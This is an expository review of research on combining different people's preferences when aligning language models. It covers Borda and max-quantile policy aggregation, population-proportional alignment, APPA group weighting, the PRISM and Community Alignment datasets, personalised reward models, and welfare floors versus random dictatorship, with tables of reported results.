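Another way to handle mismatched reward scales is to use only each person's ranking of the possible policies. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Their version of the Borda count adds up these shares across people. A second rule, max-quantile, maximises the lowest share, and they prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least $1/e$, or about 37 percent.

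They tested these rules in a simulation in which software agents disagreed about which of five warehouses to monitor. In one scenario, five agents each cared about a different warehouse. With every agent's reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Nash welfare was 0.05 for the policy with the highest total reward, 0.22 for an egalitarian policy, and 0.54 for both Borda and max-quantile. With ten agents who cared about random sets of warehouses, the figures were 0.57, 0.47, 0.68 and 0.65, in the same order.

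The egalitarian rule did badly because Alamdari and colleagues gave the agents penalties on very different scales. The total and egalitarian rules used the original rewards, while the evaluation removed the differences in scale. The results are a reason not to average rewards or take their minimum before putting them on a common scale. They don't show that voting would beat those rules on rescaled rewards, and the experiment involved no language model or human judgement.

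### Influence in proportion to numbers

The rules so far usually settle on one response per prompt. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, argue that when 51 percent of people want one response and 49 percent want another, a model that always gives the first fails to represent the population. A tiny shift in opinion would also reverse its behaviour. They want the model to give each response at a rate roughly equal to the share of people who rank it first, a property they call population-proportional alignment.

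Their groups consist of people with the same favourite response, so the method needs no demographic labels. It relies on a simple observation. Everyone whose favourite is response $y$ will choose it over any rival, so the share of such people can't be larger than $y$'s worst result in the pairwise comparisons. Writing $u(y)$ for that worst result, the method sets

$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

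Suppose people in the worked example always choose the response worth more to them. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival. B's worst result is 40 percent, against A, and C's is 10 percent, against B. Each response's worst result is divided by the total of 110 percent, so the model gives A 55 percent of the time, B 36 percent and C 9 percent. By comparison, 60 percent of people rank A first, 30 percent rank B first and 10 percent rank C first.

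This mixture has a Nash welfare of 0.567, slightly more than the 0.560 from always giving B. But the smallest group gets an average reward of 0.17, compared with 0.30 from B. It receives its favourite response 9 percent of the time and a response it strongly dislikes more than half the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is based only on each person's first choice, so proportional influence doesn't ensure good outcomes for small groups.

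Comparison data also limits how proportional any method can be, because populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons. With $M$ possible responses, no method can guarantee every response more than $2/M$ of its proportional share in all populations, which is a tenth for 20 responses. The method does limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. For example, a group with 10 percent of the population can't raise its favourite above 55 percent by misreporting.

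Kim and colleagues also offer a setting that moves the policy towards the majority's choice. They tested it on 100,000 comparisons drawn from 1,297 MovieLens users' rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer the policy's chosen film to a random one, and how close the worst-represented film came to its proportional share.

| Method | Win rate against random picks | Lowest proportional share |
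|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, no majority adjustment | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, strongest majority adjustment | 77.8% | 0 |

Proportional treatment therefore lowered the win rate by about 18 percentage points. Film recommendations suit this approach because a service can easily show different films on different occasions. People may be less willing to accept a chatbot that gives a different answer about abortion each time.

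The language-model tests used simulated judgements. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on their comparisons. The model trained with DPO beat the original in 86 percent of comparisons but left at least one colour with almost none of its proportional share. The model trained with the proportional method won 62 percent and raised the lowest share to 0.09, which is still far from proportional.

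In the second test, GPT-4.1 chose between responses according to two kinds of preference, expertise and style. The differences were smaller. For style, the proportional method raised the lowest share from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50, and the win rate fell from 84.8 to 84.0 percent. For expertise, the lowest share rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 also sorted the trained models' responses into groups, which Kim and colleagues say added noise to the results.

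### Average, minimum and adaptive weights on opinion polls

Srewa and colleagues compared averaging, a minimum rule and their own compromise, APPA. They used GlobalOpinionQA, with countries as groups, and OpinionQA, with American groups such as Republicans, Protestants and people without a high-school diploma. The prompts were about what "a typical group" would choose and didn't name one, so every group got the same answer. In the five-country test of group-robust training, the model could answer each country separately.

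APPA keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward and gives that group a weight proportional to $\exp((1-h_g)/0.1)$. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. Unlike max-min, APPA never reduces a group's weight to zero. When groups' rewards on individual questions become nearly equal, it switches to a plain average.

The three models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. In one task, a model predicts the percentage of people who chose each answer. In the other, it ranks the answers by popularity and scores points only for those in exactly the right position, with more points for higher positions. If it swaps only the top two of four answers, it scores 0.3 out of 1. Each cell below gives the average score across groups, then the worst group's score, both on questions held out of training.

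| Dataset, task and model | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, percentages, Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, percentages, Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, percentages, Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
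| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, percentages, Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| OpinionQA, percentages, Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| OpinionQA, ranking, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
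| OpinionQA, ranking, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, ranking, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA had the highest average and the highest worst-group score in all six GlobalOpinionQA tests. It did less well on OpinionQA, where averaging gave Gemma a higher average score on the ranking task, and the minimum rule gave Llama and Qwen higher worst-group scores. When Qwen predicted percentages on OpinionQA, a case missing from the table, the minimum rule had an average score of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for APPA. Srewa and colleagues attribute this result to Qwen's small size.

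The APPA paper reports that APPA improved the worst group's score by "up to 28%" over averaging. That figure matches Gemma's result for ranking GlobalOpinionQA answers, where the worst group scored 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. But the worst group had scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so APPA's gain over the original model was only 6 percent. On OpinionQA, APPA's worst-group gains over averaging in the table were between 2 and 10 percent. For Gemma and Qwen, none of the three rules matched the worst-group ranking score that the model had before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only to give the most popular answer.

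APPA's higher averages are harder to explain. All three rules used the same rewards, so a policy that fully maximised the average should have had the highest average. Yet APPA had a higher average than the averaging rule in ten of the eleven tests in the table. The KL penalty and the use of new questions could account for small differences, but not for Qwen's results on GlobalOpinionQA percentages, where averaging scored 0.726, slightly below the untrained model's 0.730, while the minimum rule raised the average to 0.810. The averaging run evidently failed to learn. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which training signal worked well in these runs than of what each rule would achieve with successful training.

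The minimum rule may also have been at a disadvantage. Srewa and colleagues describe combining the groups' rewards separately for each answer, which would make the minimum rule the stricter response-by-response rule. But they evaluated it by the lowest group average, which the max-min objective maximises.

The rewards came from PluralLLM's predictions of group opinion, so no person judged the outputs. The comparison also left out Nash welfare and the log-mean-exponential rule with a fixed $\alpha$.

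## How far do groups disagree?

The rules for combining preferences lead to different models only if the groups want different things. If every country wanted the same response to every prompt, averaging, Nash welfare and max-min would all select it. The rules also lead to similar models when groups differ only slightly on average, even if people within each group disagree a great deal.

In an invented example, two countries of equal size must be given the same response, A or B, and everyone values one response at 1 and the other at 0. In the first country 55 percent of people prefer A, and in the second 45 percent do. Always giving A produces average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, always giving B reverses them, and giving each response half the time produces 0.50 in both countries. No rule can move either country's average more than 0.05 from 0.50, yet either response gives half of all people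 a reward of 0. Country explains 1 percent of the variance in what people want. If the countries instead split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90, country would explain 64 percent, and the choice of rule could matter a lot more.

A near-even split can also arise when nobody has a stable preference and everyone picks more or less at random. Researchers therefore have to separate differences between groups from differences among people in the same group and from inconsistency in each person's own choices.

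### Opposed values in five countries

Zhang and colleagues ran a survey alongside Community Alignment to measure how much people's preferences differ. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Participants read everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel advice, in a language of their own country. Each person judged 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60.

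For each prompt, participants chose among four responses. The researchers had prepared three to express particular values, with two taking opposite sides and one balanced. The fourth was Llama-3.3-70B's default response. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the opposing values with the example of a grieving user, whom one response comforts by appealing to faith and another by saying that healing takes time.

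The main analysis used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The researchers scored each choice 0 for one end of a dimension, 1 for the other, and 0.5 for the balanced response. They then averaged each person's scores, leaving out prompts where the person picked the default.

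In all five countries, people's scores formed a single peak near the balanced point, so no country divided into two opposed camps. But every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of values. The main conflict is therefore among people in the same country, and a single reward for "France" or "India" would average out most of it.

Some of that spread must be noise. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each participant saw about seven prompts per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would typically score about 0.15 away from the balanced point, and the scores of a population of such people would also form a single peak and fall in every quadrant. The survey is good evidence that people from the same country don't all choose alike, but the spread of scores overstates how far people's stable preferences differ.

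The single peak also makes the choice between averaging, Nash welfare and max-min matter less. All three will usually pick the balanced response when most people in every group like it and those at either end prefer it to the opposite end.

### Background and preference in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues looked for group differences in PRISM in two places: the topics people raised and the models they preferred.

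The researchers sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics, then estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion each changed the chance of raising a topic, holding the others and the type of conversation constant. Of 638 estimated relationships, 73 were statistically significant at the 99 percent level. Chance alone would produce about six, so background matters, but nearly nine in ten relationships showed no detectable effect. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to raise gender and LGBTQ+ identity. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region.

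People with different backgrounds also wrote very similar prompts. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts by meaning, and in 84 percent of the groups the people who wrote them were as diverse as chance would predict, or more so. Fourteen people, half of them religious and half not, used almost the same words to ask whether God exists, and every region was represented among them.

Preferences between models varied by region. Compared with the ranking of 21 models by all participants, one model rose seven places among people born in Africa, and another fell seven among people born in Asia. These shifts may overstate regional differences, because many models in the middle of the ranking were nearly tied, and their places also changed when Kirk and colleagues drew different random samples of 100 people. Average scores differed very little between groups.

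Even small average differences between groups can leave some people worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing one model for everyone by its average rating among 100 Americans. When all 100 were White, the chosen model tended to get a higher average rating from the whole American sample than when the 100 were representative, but non-White participants were worse off. The experiment doesn't show whether the groups had different tastes or had asked about different things.

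No model came close to being everyone's first choice. Americans chose their most popular model in about 45 percent of the opening turns in which it appeared, usually alongside three others. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, but they still chose another model more than half the time.

Opinion polls show more clearly how much a group label explains. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares real answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, with answers from language models that played the respondents. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5 percent of the variation among real people and up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. Experiments that use a language model to play demographic groups may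 therefore make the groups seem much more distinct than they are, and so exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters.

### When one person gives two answers

A few PRISM participants happened to rate the same response to the same prompt twice. Their two scores differed by a median of 1 point out of 100 but an average of 5.8 points, so most repeat ratings were close and a few were far apart. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties.

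People are less consistent when they have to name a favourite. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, two years later and had them talk to four models at once. Participants then ranked the four conversations and rated them on a scale in the same sitting, but the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8 percent of the time. Their general wishes were more stable, with 92 percent agreeing that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

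This much inconsistency makes simple agreement rates hard to interpret. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, cite agreement of about 63 percent between annotators in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. That could mean that people want different things. But if everyone preferred the same response and picked it with probability $p$, two people would agree with probability

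$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which equals 63 percent when $p$ is about 0.755. A population with identical tastes that errs on one choice in four would produce the same figure. To find stable disagreement, researchers have to test whether knowing something about a person helps to predict choices that they haven't yet seen.

### Does knowing the group help?

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models on PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from two existing reward models, OpenAssistant's and the larger Tülu 3, and held out 15 percent of each country's participants for testing.

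Their method, SCPO, uses the existing model as a stand-in for mainstream taste. It gives less weight to a comparison the more strongly the model disagrees with the annotator, on the theory that extreme disagreements are more likely to be errors or unusual views. Some versions also discard comparisons where the existing model agrees with the annotator. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over the seven countries.

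| Starting model | Before country training | Ordinary training on the country's data | Best SCPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

Country data helped the weaker model by up to 5 points and the stronger one by less than half a point. The gains were also unstable. For example, both starting models predicted 51.6 percent of Mexican participants' choices, and the best SCPO version raised this to 67.7 percent for OpenAssistant but only 53.6 percent for Tülu 3. The test groups were tiny. A country with 27 participants, about the average for PRISM's national studies, would have only four people in the test set.

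Even the larger gains may have little to do with nationality. PRISM's responses are short and its topics controversial, so training on any PRISM data could help a model previously trained on other material. The baselines don't include a reward model trained on all seven countries together, or one country's model tested on people from another country, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is specific to a country.

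The same question applies to Oh and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA test, which compared the reward models' scores with national poll answers, using only countries where SCPO had done best on PRISM. The match rose from about 83 to about 92 out of 100 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but didn't improve for Australia. Because the three gains are so similar, training may simply have made the models' scores less extreme, which would bring them closer to the divided opinions found in many countries.

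Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested giving models demographic details directly in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They filtered PRISM for comparisons on which tastes seemed likely to differ and automated judges disagreed, then asked Llama models to predict each person's choice, with chance at 50 percent. Adding the person's demographics raised accuracy from 51.7 to 55.0 percent for the smallest model and from 52.8 to 54.1 for the middle one, but lowered it from 54.4 to 53.9 for the largest. Existing methods that learned from the person's own earlier choices were slightly better but still poor, at 54 to 58 percent. The filtering removed easy cases, so all these figures understate how predictable people are in general.

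*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar pattern for judgements of text. Models predicted annotators' judgements better when they could learn from each identified person's past judgements than when they had only demographic traits. Adding the traits didn't help once a model had the annotator's identity. The paper connects this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

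### Does knowing the person help?

If differences within groups are large and stable, a reward fitted to each person should predict that person's choices better than a shared one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment. They represented each prompt and response by a list of numbers $e(x,y)$ taken from an existing reward model, and gave person $u$ the reward

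$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top (v + d_u).$$

$v$ contains the weights that everyone shares, and $d_u$ contains person $u$'s differences from them. The researchers limited $d_u$ to a few directions so that it could be estimated from sparse data. After fitting both parts, they set every $d_u$ to zero and measured how much accuracy fell.

On Community Alignment, the shared weights predicted about 3 percentage points more choices than the existing reward model's 64 percent, but the personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within chance variation. Limiting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

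To check that the method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues planted some in PRISM's data by dividing people into two groups with opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so the method can detect strong, opposed preferences with PRISM's small amount of data per person. It found none in the original choices, but Eldagla and colleagues caution that it could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the existing reward model represents differently. They also used only English comparisons from Community Alignment, which removes most of the dataset's variety of languages and probably much of its range of countries.

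Their work also casts doubt on some earlier evidence for personal differences. The published code for LoRe, a popular personalisation method, formatted rejected responses with brackets and quotation marks that the chosen ones lacked, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98 to 59 percent. Even on the corrected data, LoRe predicted 99.5 percent of the Community Alignment choices it was trained on but only 61 percent of new ones.

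The PRISM-X experiment tested personalised models on the people they were personalised for. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the PRISM data with ordinary pooled DPO, and separately with a version of DPO that also learns a short code for each participant, which the model receives along with the prompt. Without knowing which model was which, participants compared these two with the original Llama and with a Llama given a written description of the participant. The table shows how often they preferred each model's opening response, and how they rated the whole conversations.

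| Model | Preferred after one response | Rating compared with the original, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation added 1.46 points, which was small but statistically significant, and its lead in opening choices was borderline significant. No participant tried a model with somebody else's code, so the 1.46 points might partly reflect differences between the two training methods rather than each person's tastes.

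Much of what participants shared was a preference for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds of choosing an opening response by 57 percent, and both fine-tuned models wrote more than the original. They were also more flattering and acted more like a friend, and participants favored both traits. Pooling works well when preferences are shared, but developers perhaps should not train on a shared preference for flattery. Length also explains much of the written descriptions' poor results, since the models that used them gave the shortest answers.

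Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics and written values. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall. But they identified the matching person's favourite only 32.3 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. Showing them the person's actual conversations raised this to 40.1 percent, while people agreed with themselves 68.8 percent of the time. Simulated users can therefore rank models for a population, but they are a poor guide to which individuals disagree.

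### Whose opinions do reward models already match?

Groups could want similar things on average and still be treated unequally if existing reward models consistently favour some of them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to questions from OpinionQA and PRISM. Elle then converted each model's scores into percentages and measured how close these were to each group's own answers.

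How well a reward model matched respondents depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. But the models tended to rank the groups in the same order. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

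Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt to correct an imbalance in an existing reward model.

These rankings rest on opinion questions, and most of the measurements date from 2024, so they don't show that Southerners get better chatbots. The rankings also depend on the conversion to percentages. A reward model that scores all answers about equally produces nearly equal percentages, which favours the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided.

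### Are demographic groups the right parties?

One reason to aggregate over demographic groups is that people can recognise themselves in a report that a model serves Brazilians or older people badly, and can hold the developer to account. They couldn't do that with a report about "cluster 3". Groups also supply more comparisons than individuals, so random errors cancel out and researchers can measure small average differences. And the PRISM simulation with White participants suggests that some groups can be worse off when others choose the model, even if average tastes are close.

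A group label may improve predictions of people's preferences only slightly overall, even if groups have important disagreements on a few subjects. Suppose the label doesn't help on 95 percent of prompts but raises accuracy from 50 to 90 percent on the other 5 percent. Overall accuracy would rise by only 2 points, but that 5 percent might be the prompts about religion, abortion or war, where people care most about the answer.

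The case against using demographic groups is that they put people with opposed values together. In the invented two-country example, max-min would choose the even mix. This equalises the national averages but doesn't settle the disagreement within each country, where everyone gets the response they don't want half the time. The five-country survey suggests that real countries are more like these divided ones than like countries that are each united but disagree with each other. Broad labels can also misdescribe the participants. In PRISM, 94 percent of the Middle Eastern participants came from Israel. Finer categories avoid some of this, but they leave fewer comparisons for each group.

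The case against combining preferences by demographic group is stronger for everyday prompts. Country and demographic labels explain little of the disagreement on these prompts, so rules that combine group averages will often choose similar models, and any large differences may come from simulated groups or badly estimated rewards. For contested subjects, it would make more sense to combine the preferences of people who want different answers, whatever their background. But attempts to learn individual preferences from PRISM and Community Alignment have found little that a shared reward misses, so developers don't yet have a reliable way to identify these people from the data. Demographic groups are more useful for checking a trained model, because a developer can measure how well it serves women or Indians without assuming that the members of either group all want the same thing.

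## Who gains and who loses under each rule?

Demographic labels explain little of what people want, so an average for a country or age group can hide many people whom a shared model serves badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating welfare separately for each of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators under several rules. Without training a language model, they work out how often the policy chosen by each rule would give each response, then use each annotator's fitted preferences to estimate how well that policy serves that person.

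### Measuring welfare one person at a time

Let $r_n$ be the reward fitted to person $n$'s choices, a weighted sum of 15 features. For a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, that person's welfare under a policy is

$$U_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(y,y')}\Big[\big(r_n(y)-r_n(y')\big)\big(\pi(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives $y$ rather than $y'$. If someone values one response 0.4 above the other and the policy gives the preferred one 90 percent of the time, that pair adds 0.16. If the policy gives it 10 percent of the time, the pair subtracts 0.16.

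Wojtowicz and colleagues call people with negative welfare "harmed", meaning only that they do worse than if a coin flip had chosen between the two responses. Both responses may be useful, so these people might still be far better off with the chatbot than without it.

Everyone's reward uses the same 15 features, so 15 numbers can summarise a policy. Each number is how much more of one feature the policy delivers than a coin flip would. If one feature were directness, for example, its number would be positive for a policy that favours direct answers. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Finding the policy with the highest average welfare is a linear optimisation problem, which a computer can solve exactly.

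### Two prompts under seven rules

In an invented example, a model chooses between responses A and B on each of two prompts. Eighty percent of people prefer A on both, by 0.4 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second. The other 20 percent prefer B on both, by 0.4 and 0.3. The table gives each group's welfare, averaged over the two prompts.

| Rule | A on prompt 1 | A on prompt 2 | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
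|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | 100% | 0.125 | −0.175 | **0.065** |
| Pooled training, choice precision 5 | 73% | 53% | 0.047 | −0.051 | 0.028 |
| Random dictatorship | 80% | 80% | 0.075 | −0.105 | 0.039 |
| Welfare floor of −0.05 | 100% | 17% | 0.083 | −0.050 | 0.057 |
| Welfare floor of 0 | 88% | 0% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Nash welfare, zero at a coin flip | 83% | 0% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
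| Max-min | 75% | 0% | 0.025 | **0.025** | 0.025 |

Random dictatorship picks one person at random for each prompt and gives the response that person prefers. A welfare floor maximises average welfare subject to a minimum for each person.

The first three rules leave the minority worse off than a coin flip would. The floors protect the minority mainly by favoring its preference on the second prompt, which it cares about three times as much as the majority does. A floor of zero gives the same average as random dictatorship, to within 0.001, and harms nobody. Random dictatorship can't trade one prompt for another in this way because it ignores how much each prompt matters to each person.

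Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test Nash welfare. If a coin flip is the zero point, Nash welfare also rules out any policy that leaves someone worse off than a coin flip would, because the formula can't use negative welfare. If no policy put everyone above zero, every permissible policy would have a Nash welfare of zero and the rule would rank them equally. A developer would then have to set the zero point lower.

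### Why pooled training acts like a random annotator

Pooled training fits one reward to everyone's choices. Let $\alpha$ be the difference between two responses' features, $\mu$ the share of annotators' choices that go to the first response, and $p$ the probability that the fitted model gives it. The fit stops improving when

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha\,(\mu-p)] = 0.$$

The averages of $\alpha p$ and $\alpha\mu$ are therefore equal. Everyone's welfare depends on the policy only through the average of $\alpha p$, so replacing $p$ with $\mu$ changes nobody's welfare. A policy that gives each response at the rate $\mu$ draws an annotator at random for each prompt and copies their choice. Pooled training therefore gives each person the same welfare as copying a random annotator would.

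The result holds even if the 15 features are too few to reproduce the annotators' split on every prompt, because the errors cancel out in the quantities that determine welfare. But it requires the mix of prompts in training to match the mix users submit.

When annotators always choose the response they value more, copying a random annotator's choice is the same as following that annotator's preference. If each annotator is also equally likely to have labelled any prompt, pooled training becomes random dictatorship. At lower precision, the policy also reproduces annotators' mistakes, so in the example pooling gives A on the first prompt 73 percent of the time instead of 80.

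The result also assumes that the model samples responses at the rates the fitted reward implies, but developers often use a KL penalty so weak that the model samples high-reward responses more often than this.

With a weak enough penalty, the pooled model in the example would almost always give A on both prompts. It would then match the policy with the highest average welfare, but the minority would lose more than three times as much as before. So some of the welfare that pooling loses in this framework comes from random variation in the responses, which a developer can reduce without collecting new preferences.

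### What random dictatorship offers

Unlike averaging, choosing a chatbot's responses by lottery prevents people from gaining by lying about their preferences. The designer fixes each person's chance of being drawn in advance, so someone who reports a false preference only risks getting a response they like less. If everyone prefers the same response, the lottery selects it.

Under an average of reported rewards, a person gains influence by exaggerating. Pooled training has the same weakness whenever choices are noisy. At a precision of 5, the minority in the example picks B on the second prompt 82 percent of the time. If its members always picked B, A's share of the pooled choices would fall from 53 percent to just under 50, and B would become the majority choice.

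Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that varies its responses can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, or come as close to it as desired, so a developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person.

A lottery's disadvantage is that it counts a weak preference as much as a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its average welfare can therefore be an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest achievable average.

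### Results on Community Alignment

Random dictatorship's actual loss on Community Alignment was limited. It gave all 2,387 annotators an equal chance of being chosen and lost 26.0 percent of the highest achievable average welfare.

If a share $s$ of people prefer the response with the higher average value on a prompt, the lottery gives that response with probability $s$ and achieves $2s-1$ of the available gain. With an 80 to 20 split, it loses 40 percent of the gain. Across Community Alignment the average split was also 80 to 20, but the loss was only 26 percent, so majorities were larger where the two responses differed more in average value. This is partly because agreement itself widens the difference between the averages.

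Welfare varied widely among annotators under the average-welfare optimum, pooled training and random dictatorship, and each rule left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this in charts but don't state how many annotators were worse off. The charts assume a choice precision of 100, at which people almost always pick the response they value more. At lower precision, welfare varied less under all three rules.

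Random dictatorship produced the most equal welfare of the three rules at high precision. In theory, pooled training should come close to it at that precision, but across the study's four datasets it was a distant second. The average-welfare optimum produces the least equal welfare because it always gives the response with the higher average value. Someone who dislikes that response never gets the alternative, whereas a lottery sometimes provides it.

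### The price of a welfare floor

A welfare floor works like a change of weights. The solution maximises a weighted average in which person $n$ has weight $w_n + \eta_n$, where $w_n$ is the original weight. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone who stays above the floor without help. For everyone else, raising that person's floor by a small amount lowers the average under the original weights by $\eta_n$ times that amount.

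In the example, a floor of −0.05 raises the minority's weight from 0.20 to about 0.27, and a floor of zero raises it to 0.80, the same as the majority's. The loss from raising the floor slightly further is nine times larger at zero than at −0.05, because at zero the policy already gives the minority everything it wants on the prompt where doing so causes less loss.

The floor can differ from zero and vary from person to person. A developer could guarantee each person at least what they would get under random dictatorship, or limit each person's loss to a fixed fraction of their largest possible gain. Raising a common floor as far as possible gives the max-min objective. If several policies reach the same highest minimum, choosing the one with the highest average avoids needlessly lowering other people's welfare.

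On Community Alignment, the floors removed the harm as intended, but average welfare fell further as they tightened towards zero. This drop came from a few people, the only ones whose floors affected the solution. If one of them had not taken part, the policy could have moved back towards the average-welfare optimum, and everybody else would have gained. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited each person's loss to 5 percent of that person's maximum.

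Max-min protection is especially demanding when every individual counts as a separate party. If just two of the 2,387 annotators have exactly opposite preferences, any policy that is better than a coin flip for one is worse for the other. The highest possible minimum is then zero, the value of a coin flip. With enough conflicting preferences, a coin flip is the only policy that harms nobody.

Developers can apply a floor to a group's average instead of to each person. This usually reduces overall welfare less, because opposed preferences within the group cancel out, but it doesn't protect the group members whom the policy serves worst. Setting the floor slightly below zero can also keep one unusual person from determining the policy for everyone.

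### How reliable are the individual results?

Errors in the fitted preferences can look like disagreement. Even if all the annotators wanted exactly the same things, their fitted preferences would differ, because each person's 15 weights are estimated from an average of 57 comparisons. Some people might then appear worse off than chance, random dictatorship would appear to lose welfare, and a careless annotator could make a welfare floor appear to greatly reduce overall welfare.

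Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rules to three sets of human choices besides Community Alignment. One records which of two patients people would give a kidney to. In another, 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a food charity, each made 45 choices about where donations should go. The third comes from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which participants chose which group of people or animals to save in an accident.

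In the table, the average split is how people divide, on average, between the more and less popular options, according to their fitted preferences. Accuracy is the share of a person's choices correctly predicted by a model fitted to that person's other choices. For the last column, the researchers randomly divided everyone's choices into two halves, used each half to estimate how each person's participation affects every other person's welfare, and correlated the two sets of estimates.

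| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average split | Accuracy on held-out choices | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83 to 17 | 87.8% | 0.90 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 80 to 20 | 74.5% | 0.39 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76 to 24 | 79.5% | 0.46 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 70 to 30 | 60.1% | 0.08 |

Random dictatorship lost more welfare where opinion was more evenly split. But the largest welfare loss was in the Moral Machine dataset, which also had by far the least reliable estimates. Its models predicted held-out choices worse than assigning 50 percent to each option would, with an average log loss of 1.005 compared with 0.693. Much of the apparent disagreement in that dataset may therefore be noise.

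The correlation of 0.39 on Community Alignment means that the estimated effects of one person on another are too noisy to identify which individuals make which others worse off. Using all the data instead of half would help, but the standard correction for test length raises the correlation only to about 0.56. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report a similar test for each person's welfare.

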